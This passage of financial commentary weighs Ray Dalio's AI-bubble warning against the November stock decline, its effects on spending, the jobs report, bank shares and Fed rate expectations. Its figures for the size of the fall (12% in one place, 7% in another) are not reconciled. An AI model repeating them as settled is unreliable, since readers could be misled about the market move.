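Dalio gave his warning in Singapore a day after the S&P 500 set its record. The rise in interest rates that worried him continued, and ten-year Treasury yields went above 5% in November.

Dalio's timing looks less impressive over a longer period. At its lowest close in November, the S&P 500 was still nearly 6% higher than on the day he published his essay a year earlier. By 4 December it was almost 12% higher.

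Dalio could also reply that the bubble has not burst, so the fall in November can't show how bubbles burst. The 12% fall was partly reversed within two weeks, and falls like that are common even in years without serious trouble. But if he is right, the need for cash has not burst the bubble, even though interest rates were rising, AI companies were borrowing heavily and Anthropic had just sold a record amount of stock.

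### Spending, jobs and credit

Dalio would expect the fall to reduce spending. If Americans spend 3.2 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose, a 7% fall in the whole market would lower their consumer spending by about $130 billion a year, or 0.6%. Most of that reduction would take months to appear.

There was little sign of economic damage by early December. The University of Michigan's measure of consumer sentiment rose sharply in November, and the discount chain TJX reported that month that its sales had risen 6%. The cosmetics retailer Ulta and the grocer Kroger both raised their profit forecasts on 4 December. But KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) notes that economic growth came largely from AI construction and from the spending of richer households. Both depend on AI stocks more than most of the economy does, so a longer fall could do more damage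 than one would expect from the average figures.

Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, although economists had expected a gain of at least 85,000. The fall in shares is unlikely to have caused the loss, because the government counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and the worst week for shares began on the 16th. Unemployment fell slightly, to 4%, mostly because people stopped looking for work.

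Lenders did not seem to be in trouble. Bank shares rose on 27 November, led by JPMorgan Chase, which suggests investors did not expect banks to lose much on loans to AI companies or their shareholders. The doubts were about particular borrowers, such as Oracle, CoreWeave and SoftBank.

The weak jobs report even helped some of the companies that rely on borrowing, because it led traders to expect two Federal Reserve rate rises in 2027 instead of three. They still saw a 95% chance of a rise at the meeting on 8 and 9 December.
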